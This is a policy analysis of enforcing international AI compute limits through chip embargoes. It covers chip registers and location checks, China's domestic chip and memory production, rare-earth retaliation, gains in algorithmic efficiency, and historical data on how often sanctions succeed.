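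These figures assume that owners aren't disguising their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Such a facility could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 3 to 29 days. Detection from outside is therefore unreliable for the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in some draft agreements. It is more useful for a limit of 10²⁷, which 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach.

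Their confidence in tracking assumes that governments carry it out properly. Past smuggling doesn't prove them wrong, because today's controls license sales and don't follow each chip afterwards. But the lower the limit on computation, the fewer chips can go missing before tracking fails to enforce it. If a register covered 20 million chips and lost track of one in 100,000, the 200 missing chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about five months. Few systems for tracking goods are that accurate. Improvements in training methods also push the limit down, because they reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model.

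### Registers and location checks

A chip register would record each chip's owner, location and transfers. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. The reported gap at Megaspeed emerged from comparing what the company had imported with what Nvidia could find at its sites. With a register, inspectors could routinely make that comparison for every large owner and begin looking for missing chips within weeks.

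No international register of chips exists, but the monthly reports under the November rule are a small step towards one. The reports include the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). However, they cover only the exempt shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries, and they don't track where a chip goes after it is delivered. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

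Location checks could keep a register up to date between inspections. A trusted server sends a message that only one particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. This method can distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but it can't identify a building or show what the chip is computing.

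Adoption of location checks has barely begun. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. The November rule relies on customer checks and records instead.

Location checks would help least with the chips that smugglers have already moved, whose owners have no reason to install the software. A chip that stops responding may also be broken, switched off or disconnected for ordinary security reasons. To find out why, someone has to visit the data centre, and the host country has to let them in.

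## How long would control over chip supply last?

Even an embargo without leaks would weaken over time. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that states that fear being cut off from an economic network may try to do without it, reshape it or turn it against the stronger side.

An embargo creates a market for substitutes. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few had reason to choose Huawei's slower ones. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company's market share in China dropped to zero, Tom's Hardware reports, although H200 sales later revived it. After its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei claimed, without giving figures, that its Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese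 suppliers to meet 86 per cent of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

Other buyers also have a reason to reduce their dependence, since a supplier that cuts off one customer could cut off another. Chatham House links the growth of national AI programmes to the unpredictability of US policy. For now these countries have few other suppliers. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, but it has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home.

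### Advanced chips without EUV

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relies on DUV immersion machines. SMIC prints finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned with the previous one, so fewer chips work. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Huawei AI chip, while TSMC takes about three months with a similar process.

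SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, probably in 2028, to be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3, and doubts that SMIC can get beyond the 5 nm class before 2030.

Large chips suffer most from a poor process. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without a defect shrinks exponentially as the dies get bigger. Suppose that 70 per cent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. For an AI die of 800 square millimetres, the same process would yield:

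0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent

Huawei cut its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. On the same assumption, this would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. The new chip has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

SMIC has enough factory space. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of AI dies.

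### Memory limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship. Epoch AI calculated the total from the memory that Huawei could get for each kind of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM, probably Chinese |
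| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms bought roughly 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

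The main Chinese replacement comes from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI explains the gap by multiplying two ratios. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia's output of computing power is therefore nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to about 11, but the ratio of computing power per gigabyte rises to about 9, so the gap is still roughly a hundredfold.

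In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM production grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei's output is still large compared with the proposed compute limits. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are together about as fast as 120,000 H100s and could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in eight months on the assumptions used earlier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 chips of the same type at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would need about a year for the same run.

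In practice both runs would take longer, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. It intends to use the new data centre to run models, not to train them. But China is close to being able to exceed even the highest proposed ceiling with chips from its own factories.

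### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

Those factories still depend on foreign equipment. ASML sold 70 per cent of its DUV immersion machines to Chinese buyers in 2024, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion that year with the five leading American and allied equipment suppliers, 66 per cent more than in 2022.

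Existing controls keep the best DUV machines out of China altogether, but they withhold older ones only from particular companies. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. US rules restricted one factory because it made advanced chips, while the other could import equipment on the claim that it made only older types.

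Purchases have since slowed. TrendForce (2026) reported in July that China would account for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales in 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025. The machines already in China could last for up to 30 years with proper servicing. CNAS expects them to degrade significantly within a year without ASML's maintenance. Patel and colleagues thought a ban on all equipment and servicing with any American content could leave Chinese factories crippled or inoperable within six months. Nobody has tested either estimate, and both come from advocates of tighter controls.

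China has begun to make its own DUV immersion machines. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leads the work, and about five machines are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). TrendForce (2026) cites a later Financial Times report of 12 machines by the end of 2026, though the two reports may not describe the same project. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Chinese chipmakers are still testing the domestic machines on simpler chips.

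Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* names SMIC and CXMT among the first buyers of the machines. A bill in the US Congress would cut both companies off from ASML's sales and servicing, so even a poor domestic machine is useful to them as a backup.

A Chinese EUV machine is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, but CNAS writes that it would not be commercially viable before 2030. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claims an output of more than 15 watts. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* notes that ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018.

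Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that their controls are pointless.

Huawei also has a plan for doing without EUV. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of circuits so that more transistors fit into the same area. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process this way by 2031, although its chips would use more power and cost more. The first AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030. Most of the machines that bond the layers fall outside the export controls, so suppliers that watched only lithography would miss this route.

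### Did the controls delay China or push it towards independence?

Epoch AI believes the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive, and expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC. But SMIC was already about four years behind when it began making 14 nm chips in 2019, so most of that gap predates the strictest controls.

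ASML's finance chief has argued that the MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has a financial interest in this argument because tighter controls would reduce its sales, but some forecasts support it. Bernstein Research, for example, expects Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market to rise from 28 per cent in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028.

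CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for over a decade and would continue with or without new restrictions. Continued sales may even help that effort. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese factories often set up a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both to calibrate the domestic tool.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. When ASML's better machine is unavailable, a Chinese toolmaker can win the customer, but the customer's factory then makes fewer chips than it would have with ASML's machine. China becomes more independent while producing less. This is good for a supplier that wants a few years' lead, but worrying if an agreement has to last for decades.

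### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. The ban was widely seen as retaliation for new US controls on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers ran short of magnets within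 weeks, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago.

China went further in October 2025, adding five more elements to its export controls and claiming authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The claim resembled the one the United States makes under its foreign direct product rule. A foreign company could have needed a Chinese licence if these materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of a product's value. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff and export controls on critical software.

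Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed on a truce in which each government suspended some of its export controls to get relief from the other's. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later that month it also extended the suspension of the 2024 mineral ban, to 27 January. The April 2025 licences and a ban on exports to US military users remain in force. The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January, and VOA reports that Washington has announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

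A holdout with such a chokepoint can make a chip embargo expensive for industries that have nothing to do with AI. Carmakers and arms companies in the supplier states would then press their governments to relax the embargo. The potential holdout with the most chips has a chokepoint of this kind, though most of the others do not.

China's control over rare earths also weakens when China uses it. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to about 60 per cent. In 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Supplier states planning an embargo would benefit from building mines, refineries and stockpiles first, because retaliation hurts most while they have no alternative supply.

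### Fewer chips, better algorithms

Suppose a holdout owns 1 million H100-equivalents, loses a fifth of them each year and can neither buy nor make more. After three years it has:

1,000,000 × 0.8³ = 512,000

Meanwhile, developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, each chip does the work of 3³ = 27 chips with the original algorithms. The remaining chips are then worth:

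512,000 × 27 ≈ 13.8 million of the original chips

The holdout has lost almost half its chips, but it can do nearly 14 times as much as before with the rest. This assumes that it loses a fifth of its chips each year, but a faster loss wouldn't change the conclusion much. If a third of the chips failed each year, the remainder would still do the work of about 8 million chips. Two-thirds would have to fail each year to cancel out the gains from better algorithms.

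Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. The estimate came from a statistical model fitted to more than 200 evaluations of language models. Halving every eight months means that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in a 2025 essay that the factor had reached about 4.

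| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Value of the 512,000 chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | 2.5 million |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8× | 3.0 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8× | 11.2 million |
| The example above | 3× | 13.8 million |
| Amodei | 4× | 32.8 million |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3× | 76.2 million |

The results differ by a factor of 30, but in every row the holdout can do more at the end than when the embargo began. Any gain above 1.25-fold a year more than offsets the loss of a fifth of the chips.

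A holdout with few chips might not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attribute most of the algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large models far more than small ones. The holdout could also run fewer of the experiments needed to find better algorithms, though it could still copy methods that others publish or fail to keep secret. Scarcity may even push it to develop more efficient methods, as Chatham House suggests when it attributes DeepSeek's cheap but competitive models to better memory management and synthetic training data.

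### Keeping a lead and keeping a ceiling

A state that starts with the same 1 million chips as the holdout but can keep buying more would have 17.6 million after three years if its stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did. That is 34 times as many as the holdout would have. Better algorithms don't change that ratio if both states use them. An embargo can therefore keep a country behind those that can still buy chips, and the gap widens every year.

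The members' lead in chips is less useful under a compute limit because they have promised not to use it for larger training runs. The embargo's success depends on whether the holdout can train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP when the embargo begins. The holdout's 1 million chips could train it in 29 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would need only 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later, and the holdout's remaining 512,000 chips could train it in two days. That run would not violate the limit if the legal ceiling were still 10²⁷ FLOP.

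The parties would have to lower the ceiling by two-thirds every year to keep the same capability out of reach. The largest stock a holdout could safely have would fall from about 80,000 H100s to about 3,000 in three years. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, a stock of 1 million would take about 25 years to fall to 3,000, and by then the safe number would be much lower. Stopping new supplies can't shrink the stock fast enough, so the holdout would have to give up chips it already owns or let others control how it uses them.

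## How often do sanctions succeed, and what follows for AI holdouts?

Getting a holdout to surrender its chips would take coercion, and researchers have recorded well over a thousand attempts to coerce through economic sanctions. Their estimates of the success rate range from about 5 per cent to more than half. Much of the difference comes from how they define a sanction and a success.

### What counts as a success?

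The economist Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors built the dataset behind most of the early statistical research. In his 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer counts 76 successes in 224 episodes since 1914, or 34 per cent. A long dispute, such as the American one with Cuba, counts as several episodes if the goals of the sanctions changed.

Hufbauer calls a sanctions episode a success if the sender achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result. In 2014 he scored the sanctions on Iran as a marginal failure. They had hurt the economy and helped bring the government to negotiate, but Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions.

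His figures for 1970 to 2014 show how the rate depends on the goal:

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 16 | 35 | 46% |
| Regime change or democratization | 22 | 73 | 30% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Weakening the target's military | 7 | 23 | 30% |
| Other major change of policy | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| All goals | 53 | 161 | 33% |

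Freeing a political prisoner, for example, is a modest goal. Sanctions aimed at the last three goals in the list, which Hufbauer groups as "high policy", succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes, or 28 per cent. A compute limit doesn't fit neatly into one row, because giving up large training runs would be a modest change for a state that only rents out data centres but a major one for a state that expects AI to decide its military strength.

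The United States did worse when it acted alone. It succeeded in 11 of 54 such episodes after 1970, or 20 per cent, compared with 10 of 19 before then.

### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that the true success rate was below 5 per cent. He re-examined an earlier version of Hufbauer's dataset, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of those successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or applied sanctions, and if nothing else explained the concession more credibly.

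Pape rejected 18 of the 40 claimed successes because military force had settled the dispute, directly or indirectly. In another eight, he found that the target had not made the concession. He considered six to be ordinary trade disputes and three too unclear to judge. Because he re-examined only the claimed successes, his recount could only lower the success rate.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied in *The Sanctions Glass: Half Full or Completely Empty?* (1998) that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, whereas her team had asked whether they contributed to a result, often alongside military threats or diplomacy. If sanctions weakened a government that an army then defeated, Elliott could count the sanctions as a success and Pape could count them as a failure.

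Pape's test is the better guide to an agreement that relies on trade restrictions alone, while Elliott's is better for one like the MIRI draft, which also allows military strikes. The choice of test matters most for hostile targets, because most of the partial successes against adversaries involved force or the threat of it, according to Hufbauer.

### Success according to the sender

The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers use public documents and the sanctioning party's own announcements to sort outcomes into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement and failure, according to *Economic Sanctions*, a research review by economists and a political scientist (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024).

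This method produces high success rates. The most common stated goal is defending human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 per cent of these ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the other 40 per cent are still in force. Two-thirds of the cases that have ended were successes. But sanctions with no hope of success can stay in force for decades, so excluding ongoing cases inflates the success rate. Governments also like to describe a policy they are abandoning as a success. Felbermayr and colleagues warn that the sender's goals may have changed by the time it lifts old sanctions.

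The database includes Hufbauer's cases, so it isn't an independent check on his results, but it shows a similar pattern across goals. Attempts to destabilize a government usually fail, and sanctions have done better at preventing wars than at ending them. If the same is true of AI, suppliers will find it easier to dissuade a government from building a forbidden cluster than to make it shut one down.

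### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions, and 40 would rather give in than live under them. Thirty of those 40 give in at once, and ten hold out in case the sender is bluffing. The other 60 will never give in. The sender then imposes sanctions on the 70 that refused, and the ten that had suspected a bluff concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds ten successes in 70 cases, or 14 per cent, although the sender got its way with 40 out of 100.

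Counting threats has a bias of its own, because senders may not bother to threaten a government they expect to refuse. Some successes also involve no explicit threat. A government may decide against a nuclear test because it expects sanctions to follow, and no dataset will include that decision.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data were compiled to include the missing threats. The first version has 888 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, analysed 842 of them. In 664 cases the sender made a threat first, and in exactly half of those it then imposed sanctions. In the other half, some targets gave in and some senders dropped the matter.

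Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, extended the data to 1,412 cases, of which 1,024 have a known outcome. They calculated the success rate under three definitions:

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
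| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same cases therefore support a rate of 27 per cent or 56 per cent, depending on how one treats settlements and unknown outcomes.

Of the 576 successes in the second row, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender imposed sanctions. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases, so imposed sanctions succeeded about 37 per cent of the time if unknown outcomes count as failures. The rate for threats is harder to calculate because some cases began without a threat. If threats came first in 79 per cent of cases, as they did in the older data, about 24 per cent of threats succeeded before the sender imposed sanctions.

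These figures show that a count of imposed sanctions alone would miss 45 per cent of the successes, but they don't show that threats work better than sanctions. The TIES figures are a poor guide to security disputes, because 672 of the 1,412 cases concern only trade. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the most frequent targets.

Felbermayr and colleagues see signs that threats of sanctions have become less effective. Since the 1990s, large states have become increasingly likely to impose sanctions on much smaller ones. They interpret this to mean that small states used to give in when a large one threatened them, but can now refuse because they have more trading partners to turn to. This may also help explain why sanctions that the United States imposed alone became less successful. The trend would weaken a threat to withhold AI chips less, because the most advanced chips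 have so few suppliers.

### What predicts success?

Researchers have proposed many conditions for successful sanctions, but their findings often conflict, partly because the result for one factor can depend on which other factors are in the analysis. Bapat and colleagues therefore ran a regression for every combination of 18 factors, 262,143 in all. Each regression estimates how each factor in it is related to the probability of success, holding the others in it constant.

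Only two factors had a consistent and statistically significant relationship with success for threats, for imposed sanctions and for all cases together: a major or severe economic cost to the target, and the involvement of an international institution.

Several weaker results are relevant to a chip embargo. Across all cases, senders did worse when they restricted exports and better when they also offered the target something. The estimates mostly pointed in these directions, but about half of them were not statistically significant. Dependence on trade with the sender seemed to make targets more likely to give in after sanctions began, but not when sanctions were only threatened. The cost to the sender had no consistent effect.

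Studies disagree about whether hostility between sender and target affects the success of sanctions. Hufbauer reports success rates of 46 per cent when earlier relations were cordial, 33 per cent when they were neutral and 18 per cent when they were antagonistic. Bapat and colleagues found that neither alliance nor long-standing rivalry had a consistent effect. Hufbauer's comparison doesn't hold other factors constant, so part of the gap may be because rivals trade less with each other and quarrel over more important things.

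The effect of the issue's importance is also unclear. Bapat and colleagues report that threats succeed more often when the issue is important, but that success across all cases is more likely when it is less important. These results are difficult to reconcile, since imposed sanctions showed no clear pattern. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, which is to compare the cost of the sanctions with the value the target places on what it would give up. Even severe sanctions can fail if the target values that highly enough.

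Other countries can greatly raise or lower the cost of sanctions to their target. China and India bought 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 per cent in early 2023, after European buyers had largely withdrawn. Cuba, by contrast, lost more from American pressure on third countries than from the direct effects of the US embargo, according to one estimate.

### Does the backing of an institution help?

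In the longer TIES data, the target gave in to sanctions by several states in 51 per cent of cases with a known outcome, and to sanctions by one state in 31 per cent. Bapat and Morgan had already found in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) that multilateral sanctions worked more often. Earlier studies of Hufbauer's data had found either no such advantage or the reverse.

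Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, offered an explanation for the earlier result. He analysed 110 episodes from Hufbauer's data and separated coalitions with the backing of an international organisation from those without it. His model produces an index, and a higher value means that the target is likely to make larger concessions. The part of the index that depends on the senders is:

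−0.594 × C − 1.396 × I + 0.915 × C × I

C is the level of cooperation, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and I is 1 if an international organisation supports the sanctions and 0 if it doesn't.

| Senders | C | I | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 1 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Broad coalition without an organisation | 4 | 0 | −2.38 |
| Broad coalition with an organisation | 4 | 1 | −0.11 |

In Drezner's data, coalitions without an organisation's support do far worse than a single state, and coalitions with that support do slightly better. The evidence for the second finding is much weaker. The advantage shrinks from 0.48 to 0.17 when Drezner measures success instead of the size of the concession, and only 24 episodes had an organisation's support.

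Sanctions by broad coalitions without an organisation cost their targets 3.3 per cent of national income on average, compared with 1 per cent for sanctions by a single state, so a lack of economic pressure doesn't explain why these coalitions failed. Drezner concludes that the members were tempted to drop out, and that the target expected this and waited.

The American grain embargo of 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, shows how countries can abandon a sanctions coalition. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to replace the lost American sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking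 office.

Supplier states that coordinated informally, as they do now on chip controls, would resemble Drezner's loose coalitions. But in some parts of the chip supply chain, one defector would do less damage than Argentina did to the grain embargo, because no other country can replace ASML's EUV machines the way any large exporter could replace American grain. High-bandwidth memory is more like grain, because either South Korea or the United States could supply a customer that the other had refused.

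None of this proves that institutions cause sanctions to succeed. Governments may take a dispute to an international organisation when they already agree and the target has few allies. Those sanctions might have worked without the organisation's help. The organisation's rules also affect which cases it supports. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves, so UN sanctions don't fall on the hardest targets.

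Another problem is that TIES includes trade restrictions that the World Trade Organization has authorized after ruling against a country. A country that loses such a case may comply because it values the trading system, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand to limit its AI. Bapat and colleagues state that they did not try to separate the possible causes behind their correlations.

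Even a severe embargo with nearly universal support can fail. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN embargo covered almost all of its trade, and Hufbauer calls the participation unprecedented. Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out by force. Supporters of the embargo thought it would have worked within a year, but the war began before that could be tested.

Drezner's explanation is still plausible, and it doesn't require an organisation that can punish anyone. He argues that organisations hold coalitions together by reassuring each member that the others are keeping their promises, channelling payments to wavering states, and helping governments resist pressure at home. Iraq's neighbours Jordan and Turkey received such payments. A group of chip suppliers could do some of this with regular meetings and a shared fund.

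### When the aim is denial

Most sanctions researchers study whether the target changed its policy. Attempts to deny a country a technology are closer precedents for a chip embargo. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, written for CNAS, Kilcrease (2026) uses 11 criteria, such as the strength of the chokepoint and the support of allies, to assess 20 cases of American economic pressure. She treats technology denial separately from coercion.

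| Technology denial | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War controls, 1949–1994 | Mixed | They raised Soviet costs, but much technology got through |
| Controls on Chinese telecoms firms, since 2018 | Mixed | Huawei lost Western customers but kept its world market share |
| Controls on AI and chips in China, since 2020 | Success | China has not reproduced the most advanced technology |
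| Export controls on Russia, since 2022 | Failure | Western chips kept turning up in Russian weapons |

The ratings are one expert's judgement of selected cases, so they can't provide a success rate. Comparing the cases is more useful. The United States and its allies coordinated unusually well against Russia, and Washington blacklisted 1,070 organisations for supporting the war. The effort still failed, largely because there was no chokepoint. Russia needed ordinary chips that passed through layers of distributors, and neither the manufacturers nor the US government could see where they ended up. China, by contrast, needed EUV machines, which only one company sells.

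Enforcing a high compute ceiling would be more like the Chinese case, whereas enforcing a low one would be more like the Russian case because a small leak would defeat the controls.

The success rating for the AI controls also depends on a modest goal. Kilcrease thinks complete denial is practically impossible and that delay and higher costs are a realistic aim. By that standard, the controls succeed if China takes more than a decade to replace ASML's machines. The same controls would have failed to enforce a compute limit, since China already has enough chips to exceed even a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. CNAS has also long argued for tighter controls.

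Verdicts on her coercion cases can change quickly. She rates the sanctions on Iran before the 2015 nuclear deal as a success, although Hufbauer had called them a marginal failure a year before the deal. She rates the pressure on Iran after the deal and the sanctions on North Korea as failures. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which gave other governments a reason to doubt that compliance would bring lasting relief. A holdout deciding whether to surrender its chips would have the same doubt.

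### How far does the record apply to AI?

No past case involved a limit on computing power, and the success rates above probably overstate the chances of enforcing one because Hufbauer counts partial concessions as successes. If a holdout with 200,000 H100s gave up half of them under pressure, that could well qualify as a success in his dataset, but the remaining 100,000 could still complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in ten months.

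Sanctions are also slow. Among the episodes Hufbauer studied, successes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5 years. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after 4.4 years one chip could do training that had required more than 100. The holdout might therefore train the forbidden model long before it conceded.

In most past cases, the target's economy was much smaller than the sender's. Within that range, Hufbauer finds that it makes little difference whether the sender's economy is ten or 200 times as large. This provides almost no guidance for a holdout with an economy about as large as those of the supplier states.

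The usual measure of a sanction's cost, the national income the target lost, also fits AI chips badly. Losing chips might hardly affect this year's income while threatening a government's hopes for the next decade. A government with such hopes loses more under an embargo, but it also gives up more by complying.

### Three invented holdouts

The record of past sanctions is more useful for comparing holdouts than for estimating how likely sanctions are to work against any one of them. The table scores three hypothetical states on the factors discussed above. The scores are judgements and can't be added up into a probability, because the factors overlap and nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

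| Factor | Small host state | Wealthy middle power | Great power with a chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing chip supplies | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Alternative suppliers | Few | Few legal ones, but it can pay smugglers | Its own factories |
| Importance of the issue | Low | Medium to high | Very high |
| Rivalry with the suppliers | Low | Low | High |
| Institutional backing for an embargo | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely |
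| Prospects for coercion | Good | Uncertain | Poor |
| Prospects for denial | Good for new chips | Good only under a high ceiling | Delay at best |

The small state has no chip industry or large AI laboratory of its own. It rents data centres to foreign companies, and its government wants the jobs and taxes. Suppliers can threaten the whole business by refusing new chips, and they can offer to continue deliveries if the state admits inspectors. The state loses little by agreeing, since most of its customers don't need to break the limit. It may well give in before anyone imposes an embargo.

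The main danger is a richer holdout that wants to use the small state's data centres and offers to cover its losses, as the Soviet Union did for Argentina's grain exporters. The small state might then decide it would profit more from breaking the limit than from keeping it. It would still depend on foreign chips, but the chips it already had might be enough for a forbidden run.

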